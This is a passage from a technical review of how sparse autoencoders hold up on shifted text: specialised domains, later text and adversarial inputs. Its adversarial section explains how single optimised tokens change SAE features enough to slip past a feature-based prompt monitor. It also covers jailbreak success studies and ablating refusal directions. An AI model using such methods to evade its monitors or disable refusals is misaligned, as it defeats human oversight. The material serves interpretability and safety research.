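A larger gap can come with a smaller excess loss. Suppose instead that the shifted text has an energy of 2.4 along the horizontal axis and 2.6 along the vertical one. The active direction is now vertical, so the gap is 1.414, the largest possible. But the dictionary's direction captures 2.4 and the best one captures 2.6, so the excess loss is only 0.2. The gap measures only how far the subspace has moved, while the excess loss also depends on the eigenvalues.

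This second case also settles a discrepancy in the paper, whose main text states Proposition 1 with a factor of √2, although the proof gives 2. The second-moment shift is 2.263 and γ_train is 3, so a factor of √2 would limit the movement to 1.067, less than the actual 1.414. A factor of 2 gives a limit of 1.509, which is consistent with the actual movement.

### The toy network

Lim and colleagues first tested the theory on a small network with 128 inputs, 256 hidden units and 8 outputs. They trained an SAE on its hidden activations, using random inputs with the same variance in every direction. Then they rotated and stretched the input distribution by increasing amounts, keeping the total variance fixed so that any increase in error could not be due to larger inputs.

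The SAE's gap and reconstruction error both rose as the shift grew. The correlation between the second-moment shift and the movement of the active subspace was 0.993, with r set to 8.

They also varied the size of the dictionary, from half as many features as hidden units to 32 times as many. They measured the overlap between subspaces, 1 − Δ²/(2r), which runs from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Transcoders of every size had an overlap above 0.89 with the training text's active subspace, but below 0.3 with the shifted subspace at the largest shift. Extra width did not prevent this misalignment, because all the dictionaries had learned from the same activations.

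The experiment shows that misalignment can cause reconstruction to fail, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models. Lim and colleagues created the shift using rotation and stretching, and the inputs contained no rare concepts that a dictionary could have missed.

### Measured gaps in GPT-2 and Pythia

For the language models, Lim and colleagues measured the gap with r = 64, so its maximum is √128, or 11.31. For comparison, a random 64-dimensional subspace has an expected overlap of 64/d with any fixed one, which corresponds to a gap of about 10.83 in GPT-2 Small and 11.14 in Pythia-1.4B.

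| Dictionary | Training text | Later web text | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 | 10.83 |
| Pythia-1.4B transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 | 11.14 |
| GPT-2 SAE | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 | 10.83 |
| Pythia-1.4B SAE | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 | 11.14 |

The GPT-2 transcoder fits the theory well. Its gaps correspond to an overlap of 73% on training text, 70% on later web text, 25% on the filings and 22% on the HaluEval hallucination prompts. The dictionary is reasonably well aligned on training text but loses most of that alignment under the two larger shifts.

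The SAEs don't fit nearly as well. The GPT-2 SAE overlaps only 26% on its own training text, so the premise that the dictionary matches the training subspace is weak for SAEs. Most of the misalignment existed before any shift, and the later web text added none. On the filings and the hallucination prompts, the overlap is slightly lower than that of a random subspace. Proposition 2 still holds for these SAEs because it applies to any subspace, but Proposition 1 doesn't explain most of their gap.

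One possible reason is that the singular vectors of W_dec depend on how many features point in a direction, not on how much energy the direction has. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) looked for SAE features that reconstruct the top principal components, the directions of greatest variance. A single pair of features pointing in opposite directions reconstructed most of the first component, and other features had little of their length in any of the top five. In a dictionary with 32 times as many features as dimensions and unit-length decoder vectors, the squared components of those vectors along a direction add up to 32 on average. Two features that point exactly along the direction with the most energy contribute only 2 to its total. That direction can therefore be missing from the dictionary's top 64 singular vectors even if the SAE reconstructs it well.

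### What the propositions do not bound

The propositions bound projection loss, which differs from an SAE's reconstruction error. An SAE can choose from its whole dictionary rather than 64 directions, but it uses only a few features at a time. The three-feature dictionary from the first section spans the whole plane, so with r = 2 its gap and projection loss are both zero, yet it reconstructed the unfamiliar activation badly.

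Excess loss can also make a dictionary look much worse than its effect on cross-entropy suggests. For the Pythia SAE on training text, Lim and colleagues found that about 99% of the projection loss was excess loss, but replacing the activations with the SAE's actual reconstruction changed the cross-entropy by only about 0.025.

The propositions address causal faithfulness, meaning whether the top features produce the model's prediction, even less directly. In an appendix, Lim and colleagues bound the change in cross-entropy by adding a second term to the projection loss, for the distance between Πx and the SAE's reconstruction x̂, and by assuming that the model's loss responds smoothly to changes in the activation. For normalised comprehensiveness, they can bound only how much the score changes when the decoder changes, and only if the same features remain on top. They state that this bound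 doesn't show whether the score will go up or down.

Their measurements confirm that the gap predicts these scores poorly. The GPT-2 transcoder has almost the same gap on the filings as on the hallucination prompts, but its normalised comprehensiveness is much lower on the prompts. Its cross-entropy change is smaller on the filings (0.0201) than on the later web text (0.0281), although the gap on the filings is much larger. The first step of their realignment method gives more direct evidence. They rotated this transcoder's dictionary to close the gap on the hallucination prompts completely, and normalised comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44.

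Many different sets of directions can span the same subspace, so the subspace alone doesn't determine the features. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, prove the same two-sided bound for a frozen dictionary when the model changes instead of the text. They point out that rotating the directions within the subspace leaves the projection unchanged but can spread one concept over many features. They found signs of this after training Pythia-160M on its own output for five generations. Fine-tuning the original SAE on each new model restored most of the reconstruction. A classifier using all the features also recovered, but one using only the top few still did worse than on a control model trained on real text.

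Lim and colleagues' wording is broader than their theorems. In the abstracts of both their paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and its November 2026 version, they write that the gap they define "controls OOD faithfulness degradation". In the November version they also describe reducing the gap as "both necessary and sufficient for improving OOD faithfulness". Their conclusion in that version is more accurate, stating that the gap "provably controls the reducible part of OOD projection loss". The excess loss that both abstracts describe as bounded quadratically by the shift is also projection loss.

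### Telling the two causes apart

An SAE can have both missing features and misaligned directions, and a remedy that works doesn't always show which problem caused the failure. When Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 features to an SAE, it did much better on Russian text, as the missing-feature explanation predicts. But those features also added new directions, which could have covered an active subspace that had moved.

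The two explanations predict different patterns of error across tokens. If features are missing, the extra error should be concentrated where the rare concepts appear. If the active subspace has rotated, the error should also rise on ordinary words, because they share the directions that moved. A user could group the tokens of the shifted text by their frequency in the SAE's training text and compare each group's error with the error for the same tokens in held-out training text. The result would need careful interpretation, because an activation also reflects the surrounding words, so a common word in the middle of a chemical formula may carry a rare concept.

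The faithfulness gap can't replace this test, because rare concepts have little effect on it. A concept that appears on one token in 10,000, with a squared strength of 100, adds only 0.01 to the energy in its direction. This may be far too little to put that direction among the top 64, so an SAE could miss the concept every time without changing its gap.

Changing the decoder without adding features is a more direct test. If new directions for the existing features remove most of the error on held-out shifted text, the SAE already had features that activated in the right places. If a large error remains, either the encoder is activating the wrong features or the dictionary lacks a feature for the concept. Training additional features on the remaining error can help distinguish these two cases.

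## Text from specialised domains

An unadapted SAE can fail on specialised text in three ways, and any one of them can occur without the others. It can reconstruct the activations less accurately, it can lack a feature for a concept that matters in the domain, or it can have a feature that activates for a reason that doesn't match its label.

### How much the reconstruction worsens

In the broadest comparison, Koriagin and colleagues trained a Qwen SAE on the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu and applied it unchanged to other text. On some of that text, they also tested a public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 256 SAEs and transcoders.

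| Text | Explained variance, Qwen SAE | L0, Qwen SAE | Explained variance, Llama SAE | L0, Llama SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (FineWeb-Edu) | 0.719 | 50 | 0.672 | 55 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 56 | 0.668 | 55 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 47 | 0.551 | 52 |
| Dutch | 0.568 | 48 | – | – |
| German | 0.559 | 52 | – | – |
| Italian | 0.543 | 53 | – | – |
| Portuguese | 0.532 | 54 | – | – |
| Polish | 0.510 | 52 | – | – |
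| Russian | 0.455 | 57 | 0.657 | 54 |
| Japanese | 0.348 | 58 | – | – |

The share of variance that the Qwen SAE leaves unexplained rises from 28% on general text to 31% on UN debates, 43% on chemistry, 55% on Russian and 65% on Japanese. The increase is small for the debates, which are formal English prose. The increase for chemistry is about the same as for Dutch or German.

Some of the loss on the chemistry text may come from the style of machine-written answers rather than from the chemistry. The text comes from CAMEL, a project in which language models converse with each other, so a model probably wrote it, which would also fit its very low cross-entropy. A user with a collection of chemistry papers could therefore see a larger or smaller drop.

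Among the languages, the SAE does best on Dutch and German, the closest relatives of English, and worst on the two that don't use the Latin alphabet. Japanese gained most from adaptation, and Koriagin and colleagues suggest that this is because of its writing system and the mostly English training text. Seven languages are too few to separate the effect of script from that of how much of each language ended up in FineWeb-Edu. A shortage of active features doesn't explain the SAE's failures, since it uses ten more features per token on Japanese than on Dutch and still reconstructs Japanese much worse.

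Specialised documents also tend to be long, and length is itself a shift from the training data. He et al. cut their training documents to 1,024 tokens, then tested the SAEs on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. Comparing long contracts with short web pages would mix the effect of length with the effect of subject.

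### Why the Llama SAE loses so little on Russian

On Russian text, the Llama SAE's explained variance falls only from 0.672 to 0.657, whereas the Qwen SAE's falls from 0.719 to 0.455. Adding 1,024 features trained on Russian lowered cross-entropy loss by 2.656 for Qwen but by only 0.127 for Llama. The original Llama SAE therefore seems to have had much less error to correct, and the contrast between the two SAEs is probably not specific to explained variance.

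The training text is an obvious possible cause. He et al. trained on SlimPajama, sampling each of its parts in proportion to its size. Cerebras describes *SlimPajama-627B* as primarily English, with some non-English files in the Wikipedia part, which makes up 3.8% of the data. SlimPajama is a cleaned version of RedPajama. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu et al. (2024) describe that collection as a reproduction of the training data for Meta's LLaMA model, whose Wikipedia part covers 20 languages. Russian is probably one of them.

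The Llama SAE had probably seen some Russian, but not much. If the 20 languages had equal shares, Russian would make up 0.19% of SlimPajama, or about one token in 530. Under the rule Templeton and colleagues found, an SAE with about 32,000 live features has an even chance of learning a concept that appears once in 32,000 tokens. A concept found only in Russian text would then have to appear about once in every 60 Russian tokens, and only the most common words are that frequent. The SAE could have learned a few broad features for Russian text, but hardly a wide range of Russian concepts.

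A few broad features might be enough for a good score. If Russian activations differ from English ones mostly by a common offset, one or two features could supply the offset, and features learned from English could do the rest. Nobody has tested this for the Llama SAE, and other explanations are just as plausible:

- The models differ. Llama may represent Russian and English more similarly than Qwen does.
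- The depths differ. Both SAEs read layer 24, but Llama has 32 layers and Qwen has 28, so the Qwen SAE is closer to the output, where activations may depend more on the language of the next word.
- The baselines differ. FineWeb-Edu is the Qwen SAE's own training text but not the Llama SAE's. He and colleagues set their thresholds so that an average of 50 features would be active on SlimPajama, and Koriagin and colleagues counted 55 on FineWeb-Edu. The figure of 0.672 may therefore already include a small loss from shift.

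SlimPajama's variety didn't help much with chemistry. Scientific papers from arXiv make up 4.6% of SlimPajama, but the Llama SAE's explained variance fell by 0.121 on the chemistry text, compared with 0.148 for the Qwen SAE.

Training a separate SAE on each collection of text for the same model would show how much the training text matters. An existing experiment makes this comparison for web text and chat text.

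### Refusal in web-trained and chat-trained SAEs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using text from the Pile and the other using LmSys-Chat-1M, a large set of chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings.

| Training text | Test text | Explained variance | L0 | Cross-entropy change |
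|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 0.812 | 57 | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat | 0.754 | 75 | 0.502 |
| Pile | Pile | 0.808 | 63 | 0.280 |
| Chat | Pile | 0.742 | 71 | 0.616 |

Each SAE does better on the kind of text it was trained on, but on these numbers the Pile SAE looks usable for chat. Kissane and colleagues then tested the SAEs on a concept that matters for safety, the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activation on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. Earlier work had shown that removing this direction from a model's activations stops the model from refusing harmful requests. The researchers computed the direction from 64 pairs of instructions and checked how well each SAE's features could rebuild it.

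A single feature of the chat SAE approximated the direction at least as well as 32 features of the Pile SAE combined. The chat SAE's two most important features for the task activated at the end of harmful requests. The Pile SAE's top feature often activated at the end of the assistant's reply, and its second activated on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile SAE also had a feature related to harm, but it activated on words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared. The researchers' explanation is that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but very few harmful instructions, so the SAE learned a feature for the common concept but not for the rare one.

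They also removed one feature's direction at a time from the model's activations while it responded to 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat feature prevented more refusals than removing the Pile feature, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. They read some of the responses to check that the model still worked, but didn't measure whether its general ability had declined.

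The training text mattered more than whether the activations came from the base or chat model. An SAE trained on the *base* model's activations on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the *chat* model's activations on the Pile. Relevance seemed to matter more than quantity, since an SAE trained on 100 million tokens of instructions alone also did better than the Pile SAE.

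Training only one SAE for each combination of model and text is a real weakness. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with different random starts shared only 30% of their features in one test on Llama 3 8B, so an SAE could gain or miss a refusal feature by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the SAEs trained on chat text did better with both versions of the model, and because the same paper reports that ReLU SAEs, the type used here, are more stable than Top-K ones. Two other limitations are that the model has only half a billion parameters and that a much wider SAE trained on web text might also have found the feature.

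In a larger test, He and colleagues applied 64 of their SAEs to the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations. They found no significant deterioration in L0 or cross-entropy change, except at the last layer. With one mid-layer SAE, the cross-entropy change was 0.090, compared with 0.162 for the base model on ordinary text, though they warn that chat may simply be more tolerant of errors. More importantly, an SAE can lack a feature for one concept and still score well on averages over thousands of ordinary tokens. The Pile SAE explained 75% of the variance on chat text but had no good feature for refusal.

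### Probes on altered text

A feature can also exist and have a sensible label but still fail in the new domain. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures using probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal state. Their SAE probe used the features whose average strengths differed most between the two classes. They compared it with a baseline of logistic regression on the raw activations.

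They trained both on ordinary examples from Gemma-2-9B and tested them under covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the question stays the same. There were eight altered datasets, each with 300 test examples:

- Three used another language. One of these asked whether a text contained the phrase "living room".
- Three asked about historical figures, with altered names or with cartoon characters in place of the people.
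- Two were harder versions of standard tests of grammar and of logical entailment.

The baseline generalised better overall. The activations therefore still contained useful information on the altered text, and the chosen features missed some of it.

The SAE probe may have done badly on some tasks because it relied on features that only happened to match the answer in the training examples. To test this on three such tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues had one language model describe the probe's eight features and another rank the descriptions by relevance, then removed the lowest-ranked features. Cutting from eight features to one raised the AUROC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on entailment. Pruning failed on the third task, which asked whether a historical figure was a politician. (The main text reports a 0.077 increase on this task, but the appendix describes a failure,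 and the researchers conclude that the task needs all eight features.) Even where pruning worked, it recovered only a small part of the lost performance.

The individual features on the "living room" task show why. The altered examples were in French.

| Feature's description | Rank for relevance | AUROC, English | AUROC, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
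| Locations, particularly indoor spaces | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Technical terms about computers and engineering | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Materials and equipment for experiments | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The feature with the ideal label separated the English examples perfectly, but in French it did no better than a feature about laboratory equipment. When the researchers had "living room" translated into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. A more accurate label would have been "the English phrase 'living room'". The English data could not have shown the difference, because the phrase and the concept always occur together in it.

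Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the features themselves generalise poorly. This is convincing for the one feature they examined closely, but it doesn't show that the dictionary lacks a feature for living rooms in French. They chose the features using English examples, so they would not have selected one that responds only to the French phrase. They also didn't repeat the shift test on Llama.

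A feature's relation to the model's behaviour might even reverse between languages. *Low resourced languages get jailbroken more*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a feature in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B that predicts refusal in English (p = 0.014) and the opposite in Japanese. This is weak evidence, because an SAE has thousands of features and many of them would reach that p-value in English by chance.

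### Answerability

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied answerability, which is whether a question can be answered from the information given. This concept takes different forms in different domains. They used SAEs with about 131,000 features on the chat version of Gemma 2.

They searched for single features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them. The best features in the later of two layers were right about 80% of the time on new SQuAD questions, and a linear probe on the raw activations was right about 90% of the time. They then applied the same features and probe to four other datasets:

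- On a similar set of passages and questions, a few of the features did as well as the probe.
- On equations, where the unanswerable cases contained an unknown variable, several features and the probe did well, though performance was considerably worse in the earlier layer.
- On questions about the age of a named person, who was either a famous actor or invented, a few features did well and the probe did badly.
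- On yes/no questions, the features did badly.

Five rephrasings of the SQuAD prompt made little difference to how well the features performed. Combining up to five features improved the results on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single feature.

Heindrich and colleagues then repeated the search on each dataset separately and found a feature with an accuracy above 80% every time. In the earlier layer, the good features for yes/no questions, equations and celebrities differed from those found with SQuAD. A user who had searched only on SQuAD would have wrongly concluded that the dictionary lacked useful features for some of the datasets.

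Chance can't explain accuracies this high. On 600 examples, the size of the celebrity set, the best of 131,000 uninformative features would reach about 59% accuracy by chance. It is less clear that the features represent answerability. The invented people had common North American names, so a feature for famous actors would separate the two groups even if it had nothing to do with whether the question can be answered. The researchers suspect that the SAE has special features for knowledge about celebrities.

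The meaning of this failure depends on whether Gemma has a general representation of answerability. If it does, the SAE has split that representation into pieces or the search has missed it. If Gemma instead detects unknown people and unknown variables by separate means, separate features describe the model accurately. The linear probes are slight evidence for the second explanation, because they don't depend on the SAE and their performance on the other datasets also varied widely, even between probes trained on different samples of SQuAD.

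### Finding out which failure has occurred

A user with labelled examples of a concept in the new domain can tell these cases apart by scoring three classifiers on held-out examples. The first uses the feature that worked best on ordinary text. The second uses the feature that works best on the new examples, found by searching the whole dictionary again. The third is a linear probe trained on the raw activations for the new examples.

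| Old feature | Feature from new search | Linear probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | The old feature still works for this concept |
| Poor | Good | Good | The old feature responds to something narrower, and the dictionary has a better one |
| Poor | Poor | Good | The dictionary lacks a feature for the concept or spreads it over several |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The model may not represent the concept in a simple form at this layer |

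In the second row's case, the SAE needs no retraining, because the user can switch to the better feature and correct the old one's label. Only the third row's case is a reason to add features or train on text from the domain. Explained variance can't replace this test, because it can fall sharply while the features for a particular concept still work, and it may barely change when a feature for that concept is missing.

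The new search needs a reasonable number of examples. With only 100, the best of 131,000 useless features would, by chance, be right about 70% of the time on the examples used to choose it, so the scores have to come from held-out examples. If the new feature does well, it is worth testing on a second dataset from the same domain, since a feature that detects famous actors would also pass the first test.

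## Adversarially constructed text

Russian web pages and chemistry answers are difficult for an SAE by accident, whereas the author of an adversarial text may change it again once somebody improves the system. Researchers call three kinds of text adversarial, and only one of them is aimed at the SAE:

- Text that someone has optimised to change an SAE's features.
- Jailbreak prompts, which are aimed at the model's refusals. Researchers often study typos alongside them, although the typos in their experiments are random.
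- Benchmark prompts that tend to elicit false answers, such as those in HaluEval. These are a fixed collection.

### Changing the features with one token

Suppose a developer monitors prompts with an SAE and raises an alarm when certain features are active. Someone trying to avoid the alarm would look for wording that keeps the request intact but changes the features. Li and colleagues tested how easy this is when only one token may change. They searched for the token automatically and averaged the results over every position in the text.

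They measured success in two ways. For the SAE as a whole, they compared the k most active features before and after the change:

overlap = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

For a single feature, the change succeeded if it switched the feature on or off.

The experiments used Gemma-2 2B and 9B with JumpReLU SAEs of 16,000 to 131,000 features, and Llama-3-8B with a Top-K SAE. The texts were harmful instructions, news headlines, film reviews and sentences about art. For the 9B model with the widest SAE, on harmful instructions, one token reduced the overlap with the original features to 20–30%. When the goal was to imitate an unrelated harmless prompt, one token nearly doubled the overlap with that prompt's features, in one example from 29% to 58%. Over 60% of the selected individual features could be manipulated, and about 90% when the goal was to switch a feature off. The attack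 consistently failed only at switching on the features that were initially least active, many of which are probably dead.

The texts had only 5 to 30 tokens, so one token was a large part of each. As a baseline, Li and colleagues also replaced one word with a synonym. The overlap was then 66% to 73%, so the synonym changed about 30% of the top features, compared with 70% to 80% for the optimised token. The synonym didn't switch any of the selected features on or off.

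Their conclusion that the attacks barely affect the model's own activations is based on linear probes, which still worked on the changed text. They trained a probe for one broad concept in each dataset, such as whether a prompt is harmful. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the share of cases the probe missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. An SAE computes its features from the activation alone, so the features can't change unless the activation does. A probe measures the activation along only one direction, and the activation could have moved far in others. The encoder may be too sensitive to small movements, for example because many features are close to their thresholds. Or the model may represent the odd token, in which case the new features describe it correctly. Comparing how far the activation moved with how far a synonym moves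 it would help to tell these explanations apart.

Both explanations are a problem for a monitor that depends on the exact set of active features. The probes did better here, but no attack targeted them. An attacker who knew that the developer used a probe could instead search for a token that changes the probe's answer.

### Typos

Typos can change which SAE features are active, even though they don't target the SAE. Suresh and colleagues found that typos increased the number of distinct features active over a passage by up to 30% in their small GPT-2, and that the increase grew almost linearly with the number of typos.

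They also added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With typos in 5% of words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for a small GPT-5 reasoning model. In Llama, the only one of the three whose activations they could read, more features became active as accuracy fell.

Suresh and colleagues call the additional features "spurious concepts" that the model infers from unfamiliar text. In the Llama result, the cause may simply be that a typo often breaks a word into several tokens, and a passage with more tokens has more chances to activate a new feature. Their small GPT-2 avoids this problem because it reads one character at a time and the typos don't change the character count. But the typos were as new to the SAE trained on that GPT-2 as they were to the GPT-2 itself.

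### Jailbreak prompts

Suresh and colleagues gave 9,938 jailbreak prompts from a public collection to Llama-3.1-8B and had another model judge the answers. About 46% succeeded. The researchers then examined the features active on the last token of each prompt, using a 65,536-feature SAE trained on chatbot conversations.

Successful jailbreak prompts had more active features in total on the last token than failed ones, which is evidence that successful jailbreaks activate more features overall. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active on successful prompts and 5.3 on failed ones, but this is weaker evidence because the 100 features most correlated with failure would presumably show the opposite pattern.

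Suresh and colleagues compared jailbreaks that worked with jailbreaks that didn't. They state that they did not aim to compare jailbreaks with harmless prompts, so the result doesn't show that jailbreaks in general activate more features than ordinary text. It also doesn't show that successful jailbreaks are less familiar to the model than failed ones. The last token of a prompt carries information about the coming answer, and refusals tend to resemble each other, whereas compliant answers can be about anything. That alone might explain why more features are active when a model is about to comply.

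### Fine-tuning the model with SAE features

Suresh and colleagues derived two ways of fine-tuning the *model* from these findings. One uses their energy score to choose training examples. They ranked examples of text with typos by score and fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on each tenth separately. Examples above the 70th percentile gave a final loss more than 3% lower than the lowest tenth. Training on the highest tenth took two-thirds as many steps to reach the same loss as the lowest. The gains were minimal for Llama, whose training data probably already included many typos.

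The other method averages each feature's strength over the failed jailbreaks, then trains a small set of added weights in the layers before the SAE so that successful jailbreaks produce the same averages. On 1,988 held-out prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%. Accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.09%, and the model refused 3.0% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 3.5%. About 90% of the jailbreaks that had worked no longer did. Combined with the overall success rates, this implies that roughly 50 prompts changed from refused to answered.

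Repeating the method on questions about passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed badly raised the share of exactly correct answers from 49.5% to 58.3%. But the share also rose on clean passages, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.6 percentage points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from getting better at the task in general.

These methods don't adapt the SAE, and the second one makes it less useful as a monitor. Once a model has been trained to produce the feature strengths of a refused prompt, those strengths are no longer independent evidence about the prompt.

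### Do unfamiliar inputs make a model's state denser or sparser?

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, report what looks like the opposite result. They found that a model's internal state becomes sparser as its task becomes harder. Their main measure is the share of an activation's squared length that lies in its largest coordinates:

top-10% energy = (sum of squares of the largest 10% of coordinates) / (sum of squares of all coordinates)

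A higher value means a sparser state. The value rose with the difficulty of mathematics problems in Qwen-2.5-7B. In a smaller Qwen model, it also rose when the researchers added wrong options to multiple-choice questions or supplied context that contradicted what the model had learned. The pattern is clear in averages over a dataset but noisy for single examples.

An activation can be sparser than another by Jin and colleagues' measure and still use more features. For example, a dictionary might have two directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The activation (3, 4) needs only the first feature, at strength 5, and its largest coordinate holds 64% of the squared length. The activation (6, 0) needs both features, each at strength 5, but its largest coordinate holds 100%, so it is sparser by their measure.

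The experiments also measured different layers. Jin and colleagues measured the final layer, where the effect is strongest, and found that middle layers changed much less. Suresh and colleagues mostly used layers before the last, and for typos they counted features over the whole passage. A hard mathematics problem can also be ordinary text. Jin and colleagues came closest to a controlled shift with a model trained on artificial facts, where the top-5% energy was 29.6% for memorised facts and 30.1% for facts that required unfamiliar combinations of rules.

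The two findings therefore don't contradict each other. Neither team computed both measures on the same activations, which would show how they are related.

### How HaluEval was built

Only part of HaluEval, the adversarial test used by Lim and colleagues, fits their description of it as prompts that induce hallucinations and produce atypical activations.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that attacked SAEs, built *HaluEval* to test whether language models can recognise false statements. Most of it is 30,000 examples based on existing datasets of questions, dialogues and news summaries. For each example, ChatGPT wrote false answers under two kinds of instruction and then selected the more plausible one. The model being tested has to spot the falsehood already in the text.

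The other 5,000 examples are closer to what Lim and colleagues describe. The HaluEval team had ChatGPT answer each of 52,000 general user requests three times and kept the 5,000 requests whose answers differed most, since disagreement often accompanies hallucination. Human labellers found false or unverifiable content in 19.5% of the responses. However, these examples were still selected based on ChatGPT's behaviour, whereas Lim and colleagues study GPT-2, Pythia and Llama.

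HaluEval is a reasonable test of atypical prompts, but it doesn't test an SAE against an adversary, because no one chose its examples for their effect on an SAE and they don't change when someone improves the SAE. Much of the shift may come from the format, since short questions and dialogues differ from ordinary web pages. The faithfulness gaps on HaluEval are about the same size as those on financial filings, which fits this explanation.

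### What adaptation can and can't do

Adapting an SAE to a fixed set of prompts S means choosing the SAE that minimises

average of error(x) over prompts x in S.

Robustness requires a low value of a different quantity:

average over x of the largest error(x′) among all permitted changes x′ to x.

The error can be the reconstruction error or the change in features. An SAE can have a low reconstruction error even when its features change a lot, because the opponent chooses x′ after seeing the SAE. Lim and colleagues fit their method to activations from the shifted text, so its scores on HaluEval measure how well it adapts to that kind of prompt. The scores provide little evidence of how well it handles prompts that someone writes in response to it.

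Some adaptations can't defend against attacks on the features. Lim and colleagues' method keeps the encoder, so every prompt activates the same features as before, and a token that switched a feature off still does so. Boosting also leaves the original features unchanged. Retraining and fine-tuning change the encoder, which may weaken existing attacks. But Li and colleagues successfully attacked SAEs of several widths and two types, so there is little reason to expect that another SAE trained in the ordinary way would resist a new search for attacks.

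As of December 2026, no published work appears to train an SAE against optimised attacks. In the closest work, *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced a random 30% of the tokens in the training text with an ellipsis to make the SAE rely less on words that usually occur together. They then trained probes on the features and tested them on the altered datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. The average score rose by 1.5% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B, but probes on the raw activations still did better. In Pythia, explained variance fell from 72.2% to 71.3%. Random masking might make features less sensitive to a single token, but Narayanaswamy and colleagues didn't test this.

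Other recent papers use "stability" and "robustness" to describe different problems. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) pools features from several training runs to build SAEs that are more stable between runs, rather than under changes to the text. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) finds that jailbreaks succeed less often when SAEs are inserted into models, a result about the model's behaviour rather than the stability of its features.

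Training an SAE against attacks might also remove features that are easy to attack but still useful for describing the model. In the small networks of *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training removed exactly the 70 features that the researchers had made easy to attack, even when the network had room for all of them. These networks aren't SAEs, so the evidence is indirect.

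Anyone who claims that an adapted SAE is robust should therefore test it with a new adversarial search run on that SAE. Running the same test on the unadapted SAE, with the same computing budget, would show whether the adaptation made any difference. Replacing words with synonyms would show how much each SAE's features change without an attack.

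## Text written later than the training data

An SAE trained on text from 2020 may lack features for things that people started writing about in 2024, much as one trained on English lacks features for Russian. Adapting the SAE can help, but it won't update the language model, which may not have been trained on text about those things either.

### Three dates

The order of three dates affects what adaptation can achieve: the end of the language model's training data (its training cutoff), the date of the SAE's training text, and the date of the text to be analysed.

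| Order of dates, earliest first | Which has seen text from the period | What adapting the SAE can do |
|---|---|---|
| SAE's training text, analysed text, model's cutoff | Only the model | Add features for concepts that the model has learned |
| SAE's training text, model's cutoff, analysed text | Neither | Describe better how the model handles unfamiliar text |
| Model's cutoff, then analysed text and SAE's training text from the same period | Only the SAE | Little more, since the SAE is already up to date |

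The first order is common because people still train SAEs for new models on old collections such as the Pile, from 2020. The third order occurs when someone retrains an older model's SAE on recent text.

An SAE can't recover a concept that the model never learned, because the SAE's only input is the model's activation. Suppose a sentence names a politician who took office after the model's training cutoff. The model may infer from the sentence that the unfamiliar word is a surname and that the person is in politics. A perfect SAE would then show features for surnames and politics, but nothing about the politician's party unless the document mentions it.

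If an SAE is retrained on later text that often mentions a politician who is absent from the model's training data, it may learn a feature that is active only on that politician's name. A user could label the feature with the name and wrongly conclude that the model knows who the politician is. The feature would show only that the model's activations on those tokens resemble each other. Asking the model about the politician without supplying the later text is a better test of what it knows.

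Models know much less about events after their training cutoff. *TiEBe* (2025) asked several models about notable world events and found that accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 but dropped for those from 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' cutoffs. Most of the models also refused more often to answer questions about the later events.

A single date describes a model's training cutoff only roughly. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that cutoffs often differ from release dates, and that many models have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training. A model can also have seen little text from the months just before its official cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates effective cutoffs with a method that Cheng and colleagues developed in 2024. The method measures how well a model predicts versions of the same documents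 from different months, and takes the month with the best relative score as the effective cutoff. The result often differs from the reported cutoff, partly because recent web crawls contain a lot of old text.

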